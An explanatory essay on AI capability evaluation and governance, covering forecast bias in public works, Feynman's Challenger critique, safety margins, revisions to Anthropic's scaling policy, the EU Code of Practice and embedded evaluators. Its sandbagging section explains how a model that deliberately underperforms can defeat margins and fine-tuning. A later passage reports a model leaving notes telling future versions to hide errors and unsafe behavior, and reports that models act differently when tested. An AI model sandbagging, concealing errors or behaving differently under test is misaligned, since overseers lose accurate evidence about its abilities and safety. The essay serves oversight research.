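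Public works have a long record of forecasts made by people who wanted a particular answer. In 2002 the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Almost nine out of ten cost more than estimated. Actual costs were on average 28 percent higher than estimates across all the projects and about 45 percent higher for rail. The estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. In a later study of 210 projects, Flyvbjerg's team found that rail lines carried on average about half the passengers forecast.

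Flyvbjerg's team argued that honest mistakes would make some cost estimates too high and others too low, and would shrink with experience. The team concluded that promoters had misrepresented costs to get their projects approved. An AI developer would do the equivalent by understating L and overstating K.

Part of the gap could come from the optimizer's curse rather than dishonesty, because governments tend to approve the projects that look cheapest for what they offer. The cause matters less to a regulator than the direction of the gap, because the same correction works in either case.

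Britain adopted such a correction in 2004. Official guidance told planners to increase the estimated cost of a transport project by a percentage based on how far similar projects had overrun. For rail, the increase was 40 percent for an even chance of staying within budget and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. A promoter who estimated £100 million had to plan for £157 million to reach the higher level of confidence. The percentage is a safety margin added to a calculation, and a promoter can't reduce it by being optimistic because it is based on other projects' overruns.

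### The Shuttle's safety factor of three

NASA misused both a safety factor and a probability before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, as the physicist Richard Feynman describes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the accident commission's report.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. On one flight, hot gas eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

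The gap between a measurement and a limit is a safety margin only if engineers understand what produced the measurement. An AI developer would repeat NASA's mistake if it expected a model to fail a test completely, saw it score 23 against a threshold of 70, and called this a threefold margin. The unexpected score would be a reason to allow more room for capability the test missed.

Officials also had a formula that related the depth of the erosion to the heat of the gas raised to the power 0.58, an exponent found by fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some of the data points lay at twice the fitted value, so twice the predicted erosion would not have been surprising even if the rest of the formula had been right. The strength of the gas jet was unpredictable too, because it depended on holes that formed in the putty around the joint.

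Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

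A biased probability can do even more damage in the effort model. In the worked example, the best choice is to test for 115 days if the chance of a dangerous ability is 1 in 200. If the developer estimates the chance at 1 in 2,000, the best choice is not to test at all. Estimates can differ by much more than that. The Shuttle's managers put the chance of failure a thousand times lower than its engineers did.

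NASA also changed what counted as a failure. American aviation regulators treat a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. The original rule allowed an engine to run for half as long as each of two sample engines had run without a crack. In the Shuttle's main engines, blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set 1,375 seconds as the limit, which removed the factor of two. It then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He accepted that the new rule might be safe, since crews could inspect the blades and replace cracked ones between flights, but nobody knew well enough how fast the cracks grew.

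### Moving the threshold

A developer can manipulate either method by raising the threshold, without misreporting any number. Critics accuse Anthropic of doing this in February 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator thezvi complains that the new version drops the effective-compute checkpoints and has no gate that a model must pass before release. The policy relies instead on "strong arguments" for safety, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He thinks a company can always convince itself that its argument is strong if the release matters enough. He valued the old safety levels because they forced the company either to do what it had promised or to admit that it hadn't.

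He also objects to where the new thresholds are set. For automated research, he wanted another threshold between what Claude Opus 4.6 could do and a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The threshold for new biological weapons requires potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

Later edits prolonged the dispute. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of its researchers. Because progress also depends on computing power, a productivity threshold would probably have been reached first, so the clarification ruled out the stricter interpretation. In May, the company revised the biological threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

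Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite, which thezvi quotes, is that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead without them. The company also argues that its evaluations had become too ambiguous to support the old promises. The first reason concerns what to do after crossing a threshold and gives little guidance on where to set it. The second is a better argument for changing the threshold, because a company that wrote its thresholds in 2023 had never seen a model close to them.

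Anthropic's later conduct fits either account. It posts every version of its policy with the date and marks the changes in most of them. In November 2026 it declared the research threshold met, so the wording did not let it avoid that finding. But by then, crossing the threshold no longer required the company to stop, so the declaration had much milder consequences than it would have had under the 2023 policy.

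Outsiders can tell a correction from an evasion by applying both the old and new thresholds to the next model the company wants to release. The change can take effect if both lead to the same decision, but otherwise someone outside the company should have to approve it first. NASA's new definition of a blade failure would have needed that approval. Anthropic's 2023 policy had an internal version of this rule, requiring the board's approval for new tests written after a pause. Under version 3.0, according to thezvi, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on how little risk the model adds.

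### Models that underperform on purpose

A developer that manipulates an evaluation knows the score is false, but when a model underperforms on purpose, the developer may report a false score honestly. Fixed margins and expected-loss optimization then both fail because they treat headroom, the gap between measured and actual ability, as a property of the test and the testers. A model that hides its ability can change that gap by choosing how much to underperform.

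Suppose a model's true capability is 90, the threshold is 70 and the margin is 23. If the model underperforms on purpose, it can pass by scoring below 47. Raising the margin to 33 only means that it has to score below 37. An expected-loss calculation has the same weakness, because its headroom figures come from earlier models that were presumably trying to do well. If the model never accidentally shows its true capability, days of testing that find nothing are as uninformative as they were for the Morse code flaw.

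Fine-tuning can stop a model from underperforming, but only on tasks where it underperforms during the fine-tuning. Redwood Research gives an example in which testers train the model on five of ten dangerous tasks and test it on the other five. If the model underperforms only on secret cooperation with other AI systems, and that task is among the five used for testing, the training doesn't correct it.

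A larger margin does help in one way, by making sandbagging easier to notice. Suppose a model's two predecessors scored 40 and 50, so testers expect about 60. With no margin, the model can score 60 and pass without raising suspicion. With a margin of 23, it has to score below 47, which is lower than its immediate predecessor's 50. Redwood Research lists such breaks in a trend among the signs of sandbagging, although it cautions that many capabilities don't follow a smooth trend.

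The calculation can include sandbagging as a probability. With a loss ratio of 100, the developer should treat the model as dangerous if there is more than about a 1 percent chance that it is both over the threshold and sandbagging. The capability test can't measure that chance, so the developer has to estimate it from other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or its behavior in settings that appear unmonitored.

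UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. Joint research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI, also found that models may act differently when they know they are being tested. These findings show a tendency to conceal and an ability to recognize tests, both of which a model would need to deliberately fail a test of dangerous capability. Neither finding shows a model doing so.

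### Rules that make weak testing costly

A regulator can remove the reward for weak testing by requiring a larger margin when testing is lighter. Suppose the margin is 40 points for a model that testers have only prompted, and 23 after a full program of tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. The model in the manipulation example then needs safeguards either way, because its score plus the margin is 85 after light testing (45 + 40) and 78 after full testing (55 + 23). A weaker model that scores 33 after light testing and 43 after full testing has totals of 73 and 66, so its developer can release it without safeguards only by doing the full program.

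When a developer tests more thoroughly, the margin has to fall by at least as much as scores usually rise. Suppose the margin were only 30 for light testing and 23 for full testing. A model that scored 38 under light testing and 48 under full testing would pass the light test with a total of 68 and fail the full test with a total of 71, so the developer would again gain by testing less. Toxicologists use the same principle when they keep a default factor until someone has measured the chemical.

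A log of 100 expert-days doesn't show whether the experts were any good. A better basis for credit is how often the testers find abilities that an outside body has planted in reference models, without being told which models have one. A developer could still assign its best people to this test and others to its own model, so the outside body would have to check who worked on each.

Fixing the inputs before testing stops a developer from adjusting the loss ratio after it has seen a score of 55. But a developer that can guess the score from the previous model could still pick a convenient ratio in advance. It would be better for an outside body to set the ratio, because most of L falls on the public. That body could also pool headroom data from several companies, as the British planners pooled cost overruns. The developer's own testers would still produce the score, so weak elicitation would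 remain possible.

A minimum amount of testing limits how far a developer can go in that direction. The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has a mild form of this minimum, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It also requires testers to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The 20 days cover design and analysis as well as the tests, and the Code requires adequate staffing but doesn't specify a number. At the success rate in the worked example, one person working for 20 days would miss a dangerous ability 67 percent of the time, while ten people would miss it about 2 percent of the time.

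Outside testers can also keep their questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that outsiders run privately, with some questions held in reserve. It also quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" under one such arrangement. Secret questions prevent a developer from training its model on the test or rehearsing for it, but not from supplying a badly prepared model.

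### What the European Code delivers

The Code requires a safety margin but does not set its size, so its reporting rules determine whether anyone can judge the size a company picks. Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the European Union's AI Office a report that justifies the risk and details the margins. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, such as, in the earlier example, a new scaffold that adds 12 points.

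The report must include all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risk and explain how the testers elicited the model's abilities. The *Code of Practice* also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Random samples help guard against weak elicitation, because a specialist reading them can often see that a model failed for a trivial reason, such as a missing tool. The company may redact only what national security law requires. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version without delay.

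These rules give the AI Office most of the information it needs to audit a margin. They would give it less of what it needs to audit an expected-loss calculation, because the Code lets companies describe risk with a word such as "moderate" and does not require them to report L or K.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A summary needs only a high-level description of the results, so a company could leave out the size of its safety margin. Changes to a threshold are easier to trace, because each update to a company's framework must come with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

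The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company that takes this seriously would use a larger margin when no outsider has checked its work.

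After releasing a model, a company must normally give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. It generally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. The evaluators can therefore discover that the company tested too little, but only once the model is in use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

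In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a White House pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the pledge is voluntary and that evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on when they negotiate with the companies they assess.

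The promise went further than earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. An evaluator inside the company can also see what the company left out of those claims.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gives models a reason to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

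This work bears on sandbagging, which neither a margin nor an expected-loss calculation can address alone. If Apollo found that a model would deceive its testers, nobody could rely on that model's scores. But none of these questions concerns whether OpenAI elicited a capability score properly or chose a sensible margin. OpenAI describes all the first assessments as focused on alignment and safeguards, so they leave most rows of the auditor's table unchecked.

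The assessors have less access than employees do. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a broadcast of NPR's reporting. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, thinks interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

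The publication terms are better than the access terms. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Readers could still get a conclusion without the evidence for it, which is the same problem they have with an unexplained margin. Thezvi welcomes the program but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised.

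Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The European Code requires outside evaluators not to depend financially on the developer. Accenture is large enough to claim that it meets that standard, but an evaluator that hopes to sell more services to a developer has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

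In the latest news, from 4 December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the AI safety pilot (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could keep Apollo from determining definitively whether OpenAI's models might act against users.
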